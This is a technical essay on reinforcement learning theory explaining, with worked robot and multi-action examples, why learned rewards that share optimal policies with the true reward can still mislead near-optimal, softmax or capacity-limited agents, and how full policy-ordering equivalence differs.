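# Why shared optimal policies are too weak a guarantee for reward transfer and imperfect optimization

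## Two ways in which reward functions can count as equivalent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each step the agent takes. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces the intended behavior, so researchers often learn one from data. They collect expert demonstrations, or people's choices between two samples of behavior, and fit a reward function that explains them. They hope the fitted function can stand in for the true one, which expresses what people actually want.

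A learned reward function rarely matches the true one exactly. People commonly require that the two have the same optimal policies, so that the best behavior under the learned reward is also the best under the true reward. A stricter requirement is that the two rank all policies in the same order, including mediocre and bad ones. We need a precise model of an agent and its choices to see how much these requirements differ.

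### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition dynamics τ (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a start distribution, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, arrives in a next state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A reward received t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now.

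A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return, J(π), is the discounted sum of rewards it collects on average. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J.

Take a robot that starts in room A of a two-room building, with γ = 0.5. In either room it can stay or move. Staying always works, and so does moving out of room B, but the door out of A sticks: half of all attempts to leave A fail, and the robot remains there. Staying in A pays 1, staying in B pays 6, and an attempt to move pays 0. Three policies will be useful:

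- *Settle*: try to leave A until the robot is in B, then stay there.
- *Stay put*: stay in whichever room the robot is in.
- *Shuttle*: always try to move.

To compute J it helps to separate what the agent does from what the reward function pays for it. The occupancy measure of a policy, written η^π, is a list with one entry for every possible transition, and each entry is the discounted frequency with which the policy makes that transition:

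η^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at time t, takes a, and arrives in s′)

Expected return is then the product of two lists, entry by entry and summed:

J(π) = η^π · R = Σ η^π(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′)

For *Stay put*, the only nonzero entry is "stay in A", which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so J = 2 × 1 = 2. Under *Settle*, the chance that the robot is still in A and the discount both halve at every step, so the total for A is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Half of the attempts to leave A fail and half succeed, so each outcome has an entry of 2/3. The remaining 2/3 is the entry for staying in B, so J = 2/3 × 6 = 4. *Shuttle* never collects any reward, so its return is 0.

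The first step, from policy to occupancy measure, does not depend on the reward function, and the second step is linear. Several proofs in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) rely on this split.

An optimal policy is defined state by state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let V*(s) be the largest of these values in state s. An action is optimal if it attains V*(s). Any other action has an advantage gap of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the expected return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the robot's case, V*(A) = 4 and V*(B) = 12. Staying in A for one step has a gap of 1, and leaving B has a gap of 10.

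An optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state. This is slightly stricter than having the highest J, because a policy can have the highest J and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits. For the robot, *Settle* is the only optimal policy.

### Why a learned reward is never unique

Now suppose an observer knows the building but not the rewards, and watches the robot follow *Settle*. Any reward above 3 for staying in B, such as 6 or 600, would explain the behavior if the other rewards stay the same. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain it, since it makes every policy optimal. Watching longer would not help the observer tell these reward functions apart, because they are all consistent with the same behavior.

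*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns data. For example, f(R) might be the optimal policy under R, or the way a person with reward R would rank trajectories (paths through the states and actions of the MDP). With unlimited data, the learner determines f(R*), where R* is the true reward, and settles on some reward R with f(R) = f(R*). All rewards with the same value of f form a class, and no further data from that source can separate them. In practice, data sets are finite and people do not behave exactly as any f assumes, so the learner may miss even the right class.

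Similarly, let g be the function that maps a learned reward to whatever the user wants from it. The ambiguity in the data does no harm if any two rewards that have the same value under f also have the same value under g. Researchers therefore require the learned reward to be equivalent to the true one, but not identical. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a user wants to compute an optimal policy, a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough.

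That argument is sound, but its usefulness depends on the choice of g. Someone who runs a training algorithm for a week and deploys the result has not computed an optimal policy, and someone who uses the learned reward to choose between two finished policies is not trying to compute one.

### The same best policies, or the same ranking

In an environment with given dynamics and discount rate, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *optimality equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies. They are *ordering equivalent* if they rank all policies the same way, meaning that J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′) for every pair of policies π and π′. The literature abbreviates these relations as OPT and ORD. Both hold only relative to that environment.

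Ordering equivalence implies optimality equivalence, because two rankings that agree everywhere agree at the top. This holds even for states that a top-ranked policy never visits, although what happens there doesn't affect its J. Skalse and Abate, who assume that the agent can reach every state, note that if two rewards give the same ordering for one start distribution, they give it for every start distribution. The orderings therefore also agree when the agent starts in one of the unvisited states.

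The reverse implication fails, as a small example shows. Suppose there is one state and three actions, with rewards of 10, 9 and 0 under R₁ and 10, 0 and 9 under R₂. Under both reward functions, the only optimal policy is to always take the first action. Always taking the second action is almost as good under R₁ but is the worst possible policy under R₂.

The example generalizes. Skalse and Abate prove that for any dynamics and any discount rate, there are two rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings, unless the MDP has just one state and two actions. In that case a policy is a single number, the probability of the first action, and J is linear in that number, so the optimal policies determine the whole ranking. In larger MDPs, the optimal policies can still determine the ordering for particular rewards, and Skalse and Abate call such cases marginal. For instance, if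 every action is optimal in every state, all policies tie.

### Changes of reward that keep the whole ordering

Which changes can one make to a reward function without disturbing the ranking of policies? There are three basic kinds.

*Potential shaping* starts from a potential Φ, an arbitrary number for each state. The new reward adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current state:

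R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Almost all of these additions cancel along a trajectory. The term γΦ(s′) added on arriving in a state cancels the term −Φ(s′) added on leaving it one step later, because the later term is discounted by an extra factor of γ. Only −Φ of the first state remains. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, the average potential at the start, so the ranking of policies does not change. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) in all states.

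*S′-redistribution* changes rewards across the possible next states while keeping their expected value for each state and action. When the robot tries to leave A, failure and success are equally likely, so rewards of −5 for failure and +5 for success can replace 0 for both. Rewards for transitions that never happen, such as choosing to stay in A but ending up in B, can take any value. If R could depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution would change nothing.

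*Positive scaling* multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.

Applied to the robot, the three changes give these rewards and returns:

| Reward function | Stay in A | Fail to leave A | Get from A to B | Stay in B | Leave B | J, *Settle* | J, *Stay put* | J, *Shuttle* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Potential shaping, Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
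| S′-redistribution | 1 | −5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Scaling by 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The individual rewards look quite different from row to row, but the order of the three policies is the same throughout.

Two reward functions are ordering equivalent if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 26). These are also exactly the pairs at distance zero under STARC, a measure of how much two rewards differ. The "if" direction follows from the arithmetic above. Shaping shifts J by a constant, S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged and scaling multiplies it, so the new J is a positive multiple of the old one plus a constant.

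The other direction uses the linearity of J. Two linear functions can rank all occupancy measures alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple and shaping for the constant, so it remains to find which rewards give exactly the same J. Skalse and Abate count the dimensions of the set of rewards with a given J and show that S′-redistribution and shaping with an average start potential of zero together account for all of them. Two rewards that give the same ranking can therefore differ only by scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution.

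### Changes of reward that keep only the optimal policies

An *optimality-preserving transformation* is any change of reward that leaves the set of optimal actions in every state unchanged. The formal definition involves a function ψ that assigns a number to each state. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if, for some ψ, every state s and every action a satisfy

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γ · ψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

where the average is over the next state S′, and the two sides are equal exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

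The inequality is easier to understand as a way to construct the new reward. We first choose any function ψ and treat ψ(s) as the value of state s under the new reward. For each action that is optimal under R₁, we then set the new reward so that immediate reward plus discounted future value equals ψ(s). Every other action can have any reward that makes this sum less than ψ(s), no matter how small or large the difference.

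By Theorem 27 in Skalse and Abate, two rewards are optimality equivalent if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. The proof uses the fact that the optimal value function V* is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation, V*(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, S′) + γV*(S′)]. Any ψ that meets the transformation's condition satisfies this equation for R₂, so ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. The optimal actions under R₂ are therefore the ones for which equality holds, which are the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the condition holds with the optimal value function of R₂ as ψ.

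For the robot, we choose ψ(A) = 10 and ψ(B) = 20. An attempt to leave A has an average discounted future value of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so its reward must be 2.5. The reward for staying in B must be 10. Staying in A can have any reward below 5, and leaving B any reward below 15. We set these two rewards to −100 and 14. *Settle* is still the only optimal policy, with a return of 10. *Shuttle*, previously the worst of the three, now has a return of 9.6, and *Stay put* has dropped from second place to last, with a return of −200.

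The advantage gaps have changed just as drastically. The gap for staying in A has grown from 1 to 105, while the gap for leaving B has shrunk from 10 to 1. (In the proof of a minor proposition, Skalse and Abate write that these transformations keep the whole optimal advantage function fixed. The robot is a counterexample, but their proof only needs the sets of optimal actions to stay the same, which they do.) An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the same actions suboptimal but can change how much worse they are than the optimal ones.

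One can also count the dimensions that the weaker notion adds. A reward function for the robot is a list of eight numbers, three of them for transitions that never happen. S′-redistribution can vary it in four independent ways, shaping in two and scaling in one, so the rewards that are ordering equivalent to the original form a seven-dimensional set. The optimality-equivalent rewards form an eight-dimensional set, because any small enough change to the eight numbers leaves *Settle* optimal. With |S| states, |A| actions and a single optimal action in each state, the difference is |S|(|A| − 1) − 1 dimensions. This is zero for one state and two actions, the exceptional case from before, and 29 for ten states and four actions.

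### Where the two notions come from

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping and proved that two rewards which differ by shaping have the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics and the start distribution. Shaping even preserves the ordering of all policies, since it shifts every policy's return equally, but according to Skalse and Abate the 1999 paper does not discuss this explicitly. Ng and Russell (2000) also focused on optimal policies when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behavior. They assumed that the behavior was optimal, acknowledged that many rewards would explain it, and described the ambiguity for rewards that depend only on the state.

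Skalse and colleagues (2023) characterized the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies, for rewards that may depend on the whole transition. They noted as a limitation that people often use learning algorithms with no guarantee of finding a global optimum, so "it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy order", and they left the characterization of that order to future work. Skalse and Abate (2023) provided it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They presented both equivalences, calling them OPT (same optimal policies) and ORD (same policy order), credited the optimality result to the earlier work and presented the ordering result as new.

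The remark about prudence is a single cautious sentence, with no example and no estimate of what could go wrong, and it concerns only one of the ways an agent can fall outside the guarantee. Optimality equivalence guarantees only that a policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true reward. It guarantees nothing about a policy that is merely good under the learned reward, whether because training ended early or because the agent could not represent a better one. Even for an optimal policy, the guarantee no longer holds once the dynamics or the discount rate change. If that is right, shared optimal policies protect only an agent that optimizes fully, over all policies, in an unchanged environment.

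## What goes wrong when the agent stops short of the optimum

Most trained agents are not optimal. Training ends when the budget runs out or the return stops improving, and many methods keep the agent's choices partly random so that it keeps exploring. The resulting policy may be good under the learned reward and still have a low true return.

The earlier example with one state and three actions shows how much reward the agent can lose this way. Let the true rewards be (10, 9, 0) and the learned rewards be (10, 0, 9), so the first action is best under both. A policy is three probabilities, one for each action, and its expected return is its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Since the discount rate only rescales the returns, all figures for this example are averages per step.

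### Near-optimal and softmax agents

Suppose a developer stops training once the agent's learned return is within 1 of the maximum. An agent that always takes the third action passes this test with a learned return of 9, but its true return is 0, the lowest that any policy can have. If the developer had trained on the true reward with the same tolerance, the agent's true return would have been at least 9.

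That is the worst case, and training need not end there. A common model of an imperfect agent is the Boltzmann-rational or softmax policy, which takes better actions exponentially more often:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a))

The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows (the temperature falls) it approaches an optimal policy. Only differences between Q* values affect the probabilities, so in this environment they depend on how far each action's reward falls short of 10.

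At β = 1, an action that falls short by 1 has e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times the best action's weight, and one that falls short by 10 has e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005 times that weight. The agent therefore takes the best action 73.1% of the time, the slightly worse one 26.9% of the time, and the much worse one almost never. If it follows the true reward, the slightly worse action is the second, which is worth 9, and the agent earns 9.73 on average. If it follows the learned reward, it takes the third action instead, which is worth nothing under the true reward, and its average falls to 7.31. A developer who evaluated the agent that follows the learned reward using that same reward would still measure 9.73, because the learned reward only swaps the values of the last two actions.

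| Inverse temperature β | True return when following the true reward | True return when following the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 0.2 | 8.89 | 5.74 |
| 0.5 | 9.58 | 6.24 |
| 1 | 9.73 | 7.31 |
| 2 | 9.88 | 8.81 |
| 5 | 9.99 | 9.93 |

As the temperature falls, the difference between the two agents shrinks from 2.42 at β = 1 to 1.07 at β = 2 and 0.06 at β = 5. But at each of these temperatures, the agent that follows the learned reward still falls short of the maximum of 10 by about ten times as much as the other agent.

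At high temperatures, for any β between 0 and about 0.54, an agent that follows the learned reward earns less than one that chooses at random. It avoids the second action, which is nearly as good as the best, but doesn't yet prefer the first action to the third strongly enough to make up for the loss.

Not every kind of imperfection has this effect. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random earns 9.63 whichever of the two rewards it has learned from, because its mistakes do not depend on the reward. The softmax agent loses more because it makes mistakes that lose little under the learned reward but happen to lose a lot under the true one.

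Softmax behavior is often a design choice. In an environment with one state, an agent arrives at exactly the softmax policy if it maximizes its reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during fine-tuning works similarly. An agent trained with such a term stops short of the highest learned return even if the optimization succeeds completely.

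### Why the optimum leaves the rest of the ranking open

The three-action example is artificial, but similar pairs exist in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. This is the result mentioned earlier (Skalse and Abate, Proposition 49).

The proof is a counting argument. Each optimality-equivalence class corresponds to a choice of optimal actions in every state, and there are only (2^|A| − 1)^|S| such choices, which is 7 for the three-action example and 9 for the robot in its two-room building. Outside the exceptional case, there are uncountably many policy orderings, so some different orderings must share the same optimal actions.

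This shows that such pairs exist, but not how different the orderings can be. The geometry of the set of all occupancy measures helps with that question. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, in up to |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The corners come from deterministic policies. Since expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends only on how far its occupancy measure lies in that direction.

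In the three-action example, the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action. Adding a constant to all three of a reward's values doesn't change how it ranks policies, so we find its direction by subtracting the average of those values. The average is 6.33 for both rewards, so the true reward points along (3.67, 2.67, −6.33) and the learned reward along (3.67, −6.33, 2.67). Karwowski and colleagues prove for MDPs in general that two non-constant rewards rank policies the same way if and only if the angle between their directions is zero.

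Any small turn in a reward's direction changes the ranking of policies, because policies that were tied no longer are. But the best corner stays the same until the direction has turned far enough to make a neighboring corner equally good. For the triangle, the directions that make the first action the unique best one span 120 degrees. The true and learned rewards point about 110 degrees apart, so they disagree almost as much as two rewards with a shared optimum can here.

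Disagreement between the two rewards can be stronger when there are more actions. Suppose there are 101 actions and the first is the best under both rewards. Of the others, 50 are almost as good as the first under the true reward and worthless under the learned one, and the reverse holds for the remaining 50. The angle between the rewards is then close to 169 degrees, where 180 degrees would mean an exactly reversed ranking. Skalse and Abate expect the greatest distance between rewards with the same optimal policies to be "quite large" in typical environments, although they do not calculate it.

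### How much true return a near-optimal policy can lose

A policy's regret is the expected return it loses compared with an optimal policy. The standard *performance difference lemma* expresses regret in terms of the advantage gaps Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Potential shaping offers a quick derivation. If the optimal value function V* serves as the potential, the average new reward for taking action a in state s is

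E[R(s, a, S′) + γ · V*(S′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = −Δ(s, a)

Shaping lowers the return of every policy by the average potential at the start. Here that is the average of V* over start states, which equals the return of an optimal policy π*. The new return of a policy π is therefore J(π) − J(π*), and it must also equal the sum of the new rewards, weighted by how often π collects them. Reversing the signs gives

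J(π*) − J(π) = Σ η^π(s, a) · Δ(s, a)

where η^π(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which π takes action a in state s. Each time an agent takes a suboptimal action, it pays that action's advantage gap, discounted by how late it happens. Optimal actions cost nothing.

Two optimality-equivalent rewards have the same suboptimal actions, and a policy takes these actions equally often whichever reward one uses to score it. Only the sizes of the gaps differ. Let κ be the largest ratio of true to learned gap:

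κ = max Δ_true(s, a) / Δ_learned(s, a), over all suboptimal actions in all states

No true gap exceeds κ times the corresponding learned gap, so

true regret = Σ η^π(s, a) · Δ_true(s, a) ≤ κ · Σ η^π(s, a) · Δ_learned(s, a) = κ · learned regret

In the three-action example, the second action has a true gap of 1 and a learned gap of 10. The third has a true gap of 10 and a learned gap of 1, so κ = 10. An agent with a learned regret of at most 1 can therefore have a true regret as high as 10, which happens if it always takes the third action. The softmax agent at β = 1 has a learned regret of 0.27 but a true regret of 2.69, because when it chooses a suboptimal action, it nearly always chooses the third.

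The same formula applies to the robot over many steps. Its original advantage gaps were 1 for staying in A and 10 for leaving B, and the optimality-preserving transformation changed them to 105 and 1. If the original reward is the true one, κ is again 10. *Shuttle*, whose only mistake is to leave B, has a learned regret of 0.4 and a true regret of 4. *Stay put*, whose only mistake is to remain in A, has a learned regret of 210 and a true regret of 2. A learned reward can thus exaggerate a mild mistake and understate a serious one. A developer who compared the two policies by learned return would choose *Shuttle*, even though its true regret is twice that of *Stay put*.

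The bound cannot be improved in general. If an agent's only mistake is taking the action with the largest ratio, and it reaches the state where it would take that action, its true regret is exactly κ times its learned regret.

κ is finite for any given pair of rewards, because there are finitely many actions and every suboptimal one has a positive learned gap, but it has no upper limit across pairs. If the learned reward for the third action is 9.99 instead of 9, the optimal policy is the same, but κ rises from 10 to 1,000, and an agent within 0.01 of the learned optimum can still earn no true reward. So no fixed standard of near-optimality is strict enough to rule out this failure for all optimality-equivalent rewards.

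A developer also cannot calculate κ, because that requires the true gaps. But a developer who knows that no single mistake loses more than 10 in true value can divide 10 by the smallest learned gap to get an upper limit for κ. A learned reward that clearly separates the best action from the second best in every state therefore tolerates imperfect optimization better than one with near-ties. The limit on the true loss has to come from outside the reward-learning process, because demonstrations of optimal behavior contain no information about how bad other behavior would have been.

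### When a shared optimum is enough

An agent that optimizes the learned reward exactly has no learned regret, so by the bound it has no true regret either, however large κ is. Exact optimization is realistic if the environment is known and small enough for a computer to list its states. Finding the best policy then means maximizing a linear function over a polytope, which linear programming can do exactly.

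A deterministic policy can also be safe when the search stops early. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so any whose learned regret is below some positive threshold must have the highest learned return. In the three-action example, the threshold is 1. It shrinks as the gaps between learned returns shrink, and would be 0.01 if the third action had a learned reward of 9.99.

An imperfect policy can also improve both returns at once if its occupancy measure moves in a straight line toward that of the shared optimum. Both returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each rises steadily along that line. To do this, the agent could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow either its current policy or the optimal one. An agent that begins with random choices and goes halfway would earn 8.17 under both the true and the learned reward.

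Following this line requires knowing where the optimum is, so a training algorithm cannot do it. It can, however, measure which small changes raise the learned return. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to approximate steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy measure in the direction where the return grows fastest.

For the learned reward (10, 0, 9), steepest ascent from random choices first makes the second action rarer and the other two more common, until the agent takes the first action 10 times in 19, the third 9 times in 19 and the second never. By then the learned return has risen from 6.33 to 9.53, which is 87% of the possible gain, while the true return has fallen from 6.33 to 5.26. After that, the agent replaces the third action with the first, and both returns climb to 10. A developer watching the learned return would see rapid progress followed by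 a slow finish, and might reasonably decide that the finish was not worth the computing time.

### What ordering equivalence adds, and what it leaves open

If two rewards are ordering equivalent, the ratio between their advantage gaps is the same for every suboptimal action. Potential shaping lowers Q*(s, a) and V*(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so it leaves all gaps unchanged. S′-redistribution does not change Q*. Scaling by a positive number c multiplies every gap by c. The learned regret of any policy is therefore c times its true regret.

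The difference between the best and worst possible returns is also multiplied by c, so normalized regret, which is regret divided by this difference, is the same under both rewards. A policy that loses 5% of the learned range loses 5% of the true range, whether the agent stopped early, chose at random half the time or made some other mistake.

The converse holds too. If all suboptimal actions have the same ratio, the regrets of all policies are proportional, so the two rewards rank policies the same way. Optimality equivalence preserves which gaps are zero, and ordering equivalence also preserves their proportions. This explains the exceptional cases, which have at most one ratio. With one state and two actions, at most one action is suboptimal. The same is true of three actions if two of them are optimal, a special case that Skalse and Abate mention.

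The main benefit of ordering equivalence for training is that any policy change that increases the learned return also increases the true return, so the early fall from 6.33 to 5.26 could not happen. But ordering equivalence only concerns how given policies score, so it does not ensure that an algorithm will find the same policies with the same effort.

Scaling the reward can by itself change how much a softmax agent earns. The reward (1, 0.9, 0) is ordering equivalent to the true reward (10, 9, 0), but an agent with β = 1 that follows the smaller reward behaves like an agent with β = 0.1 that follows the true one. It earns 7.98 instead of the 9.73 it would earn by following the true reward. Shaping and S′-redistribution would not affect the agent's behavior, since they preserve the gaps between the values of its actions. The developer can correct the scaling problem by raising β, but has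 to notice it first.

Shaping matters to agents that look only a few steps ahead. Under the robot's original reward, staying in A gives 1 and trying to leave gives 0. A robot that considers only the next reward stays in A, with a return of 2 instead of 4. If we shape the reward with V* as the potential, staying in A gives −1 and trying to leave gives 0 on average. The same robot now leaves A and then stays in B, where staying gives 0 and leaving gives −10. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) contains a similar general result for tasks in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal. With a suitably shaped reward, the gap in value between actions over any number of steps equals the full long-run gap under the original reward, provided that the agent acts optimally after the first action.

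An older theoretical result shows how much learning speed can differ between reward functions. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts an analysis by Koenig and Simmons (1993) of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q* from experience, on the task of reaching a goal in a deterministic environment. One reward function gave 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gave −1 for every step. If all estimates start at zero, the learning time under the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, while under the step penalty a number of steps proportional to |A||S|² is enough. The step penalty makes every action the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which drives it to explore, whereas the goal reward gives it no feedback until it happens to reach the goal.

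If the task ends at the goal, these two rewards are ordering equivalent. An agent that needs T steps collects γᵀ under the goal reward and −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) under the penalty. Subtracting 1 from the first return and dividing by 1 − γ gives the second, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. The gap between the best and second-best action, however, should be larger under the penalty by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 at a discount rate of 0.95. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* reports gaps that agree with this, about 0.0024 for the goal reward and 0.0485 for the penalty. So even a learned reward that ranks all policies correctly may be far harder to optimize than the true one.

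This complicates the usual way of testing a learned reward, which is to train an agent on it and see how well the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a test cannot distinguish a reward that misrepresents what users want from an optimizer that failed to maximize it. That distinction is hard to apply to the softmax agent with a true return of 7.31. Its learned reward has the right optimum and its optimizer came within 3% of the maximum learned return, so neither looks defective when examined separately. The paper proposes comparing reward functions directly, without training an agent, but the regret bound it proves for its measure concerns optimal policies, and this agent's policy is not optimal.

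### When stopping early helps

Much of the literature on imperfect rewards recommends the opposite, that agents should optimize less, because it deals with learned rewards whose optimum is wrong. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that an agent's true return first rises and later falls as the agent optimizes an imperfect reward.

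The reward (9, 10, 0) produces this pattern when the true reward is (10, 9, 0). It ranks the second action first, so it is not optimality equivalent to the true reward, but it correctly ranks the third action last by a wide margin. A softmax agent that follows it gets a true return of 6.33 at β = 0, which rises to a peak of 9.34 at about β = 0.55 and then declines toward 9 as the agent chooses the second action more often.

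At β = 1 this agent earns 9.27. An agent that follows (10, 0, 9), a reward with the correct optimum, earns 7.31 at the same β and does better only when β is above about 2.3. For an agent that optimizes weakly, a reward with the wrong optimum can therefore be the better choice if it gets most of the ranking right. The angles are consistent with this, since (9, 10, 0) is about 10 degrees from the true reward and (10, 0, 9) is about 110 degrees from it.

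Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such declines occur. They generated gridworlds, grids with a cliff to avoid, tree-shaped environments and MDPs with random dynamics. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, using softmax policies and policies trained with an entropy bonus. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true return was lower at full optimization than at some earlier point.

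If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees and the agent starts in the interior of the polytope, steepest ascent on the proxy raises the true return at first. When the path hits a side of the polytope, it has to turn, and the true return may then fall.

The paper uses this to derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance on the next stretch of the path would be less than sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy's direction. If training continued, the return under at least one reward within angle θ of the proxy would begin to fall. For the proxy (9, 10, 0), steepest ascent reaches the side of the triangle at a true return of 9.47. The ratio of gains for the next stretch is 0.09, which is less than sin 10.4° ≈ 0.18, so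 the agent stops there and avoids the decline to 9.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline. It also lost true return, on average about 10% in the random MDPs and 44% in the environments with a cliff, because it guards against a decline in any reward within the angle θ, and most of those rewards would have kept rising.

With a shared optimum, the same caution is counterproductive. The true and learned rewards in the three-action example are more than 90 degrees apart, so with a valid θ, no direction is safe for all candidate rewards. The agent should then not train at all, and it would earn 6.33 instead of the 10 it would have earned from full optimization. If the developer underestimates the angle and chooses any θ between about 5 and 90 degrees, training stops at the point with the lowest true return on the path (5.26), where the path meets the side of the triangle. This is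 consistent with the theorem, which requires θ to be a valid upper limit, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the protection can fail otherwise. A developer therefore has to know whether the learned reward is more reliable at the top of the ranking or further down before deciding when to stop.

The 19.3% figure is no evidence of how often the shared-optimum problem occurs. The figure includes an experiment only if full optimization ends below an earlier peak. With a shared optimum, full optimization always ends at the maximum, so an early dip followed by a recovery would not be counted.

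A modest variation on their experiment could measure that problem. It would apply random optimality-preserving transformations to a true reward, train agents on the transformed rewards for a limited number of steps, and record the agents' returns under the true reward. No known published experiment does this. The comparison of goal rewards and step penalties comes closest, but it measures the time needed to learn good behavior, and those two rewards agree on the whole ranking.

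Random transformations might also exaggerate the danger, because reward-learning algorithms tend to prefer simple or smooth rewards among those that explain the data. A smooth reward may assign moderate penalties to moderate mistakes even where the data do not require it. If so, the typical κ could be much smaller than the worst case. But this would depend on the algorithm and task, and a developer could not infer it from the fact that the optimal policies agree.

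## What goes wrong when the agent cannot represent the optimal policy

If the learned reward and the true reward have the same optimal policies, enough training on the learned reward leads the agent to the right behavior, provided it can represent an optimal policy. Many agents can't, because they choose from a restricted policy class, the subset of policies they can represent or are allowed to use. The best policy in that class under the learned reward can be the worst in the class under the true reward.

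### How policy classes become restricted

A neural network with fewer weights than the environment has states cannot set its action probabilities independently in every state, so it cannot represent some policies. An agent with partial observation receives sensor readings instead of states and must act the same way in any two states that produce the same reading. Similarly, a robot with limited memory that no longer remembers whether it has locked the back door must act the same way in both cases. Developers also restrict agents on purpose, for example with a safety constraint that caps how often a vehicle may enter a pedestrian zone.

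Outside small textbook problems, an agent is nearly always limited in its computation, in what it can represent or in the data it has. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* describes all reinforcement learning agents as bounded in practice in one or more of these ways.

### Two situations the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose an agent faces one of two situations, x or y, with equal probability, and makes a single choice between left and right. The true reward is 3 for going left in x, 1 for going right in y and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is 1 for going left in x, 3 for going right in y and 0 otherwise. There are four deterministic policies:

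| Policy | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Left in x, right in y | 2 | 2 |
| Always left | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Right in x, left in y | 0 | 0 |

The same policy is optimal under both the true and the learned reward. But if the agent cannot tell x from y, it must go left with the same probability p in both situations. Its true return is then 0.5 + p and its learned return is 1.5 − p, so any change that improves one makes the other worse. If the agent maximizes the learned reward, it always goes right and gets a true return of 0.5. It would get 1 by tossing a coin and 1.5 by maximizing the true reward.

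The loss can be much larger. If we replace the 3 with 100 in both rewards, the agent still earns 0.5 by always going right, but it could have earned 50. The κ bound on true regret from the previous section still holds, but it guarantees little when the agent cannot get its learned regret close to zero.

Improving the sensor helps only once its accuracy passes a threshold. Suppose the rewards are the original ones and a sensor reports the situation correctly with probability q, somewhere between 50% and 100%. After a report of x, going left has an average learned reward of q and going right has 3(1 − q), so an agent that maximizes the learned reward goes left only if q is above 75%. Below 75%, it always goes right and earns an average true reward of 0.5, while an agent that maximizes the true reward always goes left and earns 1.5. Above 75%, both agents follow the sensor and earn 2q, which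 is 1.6 at 80% accuracy.

So a restricted class can be harmless even if it does not contain the optimal policy, but the developer would need to know the true advantage gaps to be sure. If going left in x were worth 30 under the true reward, always going left would be the better policy until the sensor was about 97% accurate, and the developer could not tell this from the learned reward.

### What a smaller set of policies inherits

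Two ordering-equivalent rewards rank every pair of policies the same way, so they also rank the policies in any subset C in the same order and have the same best policies within C. The developer does not need to know what C is to rely on this, which is useful because developers can rarely say exactly which policies a given network can represent.

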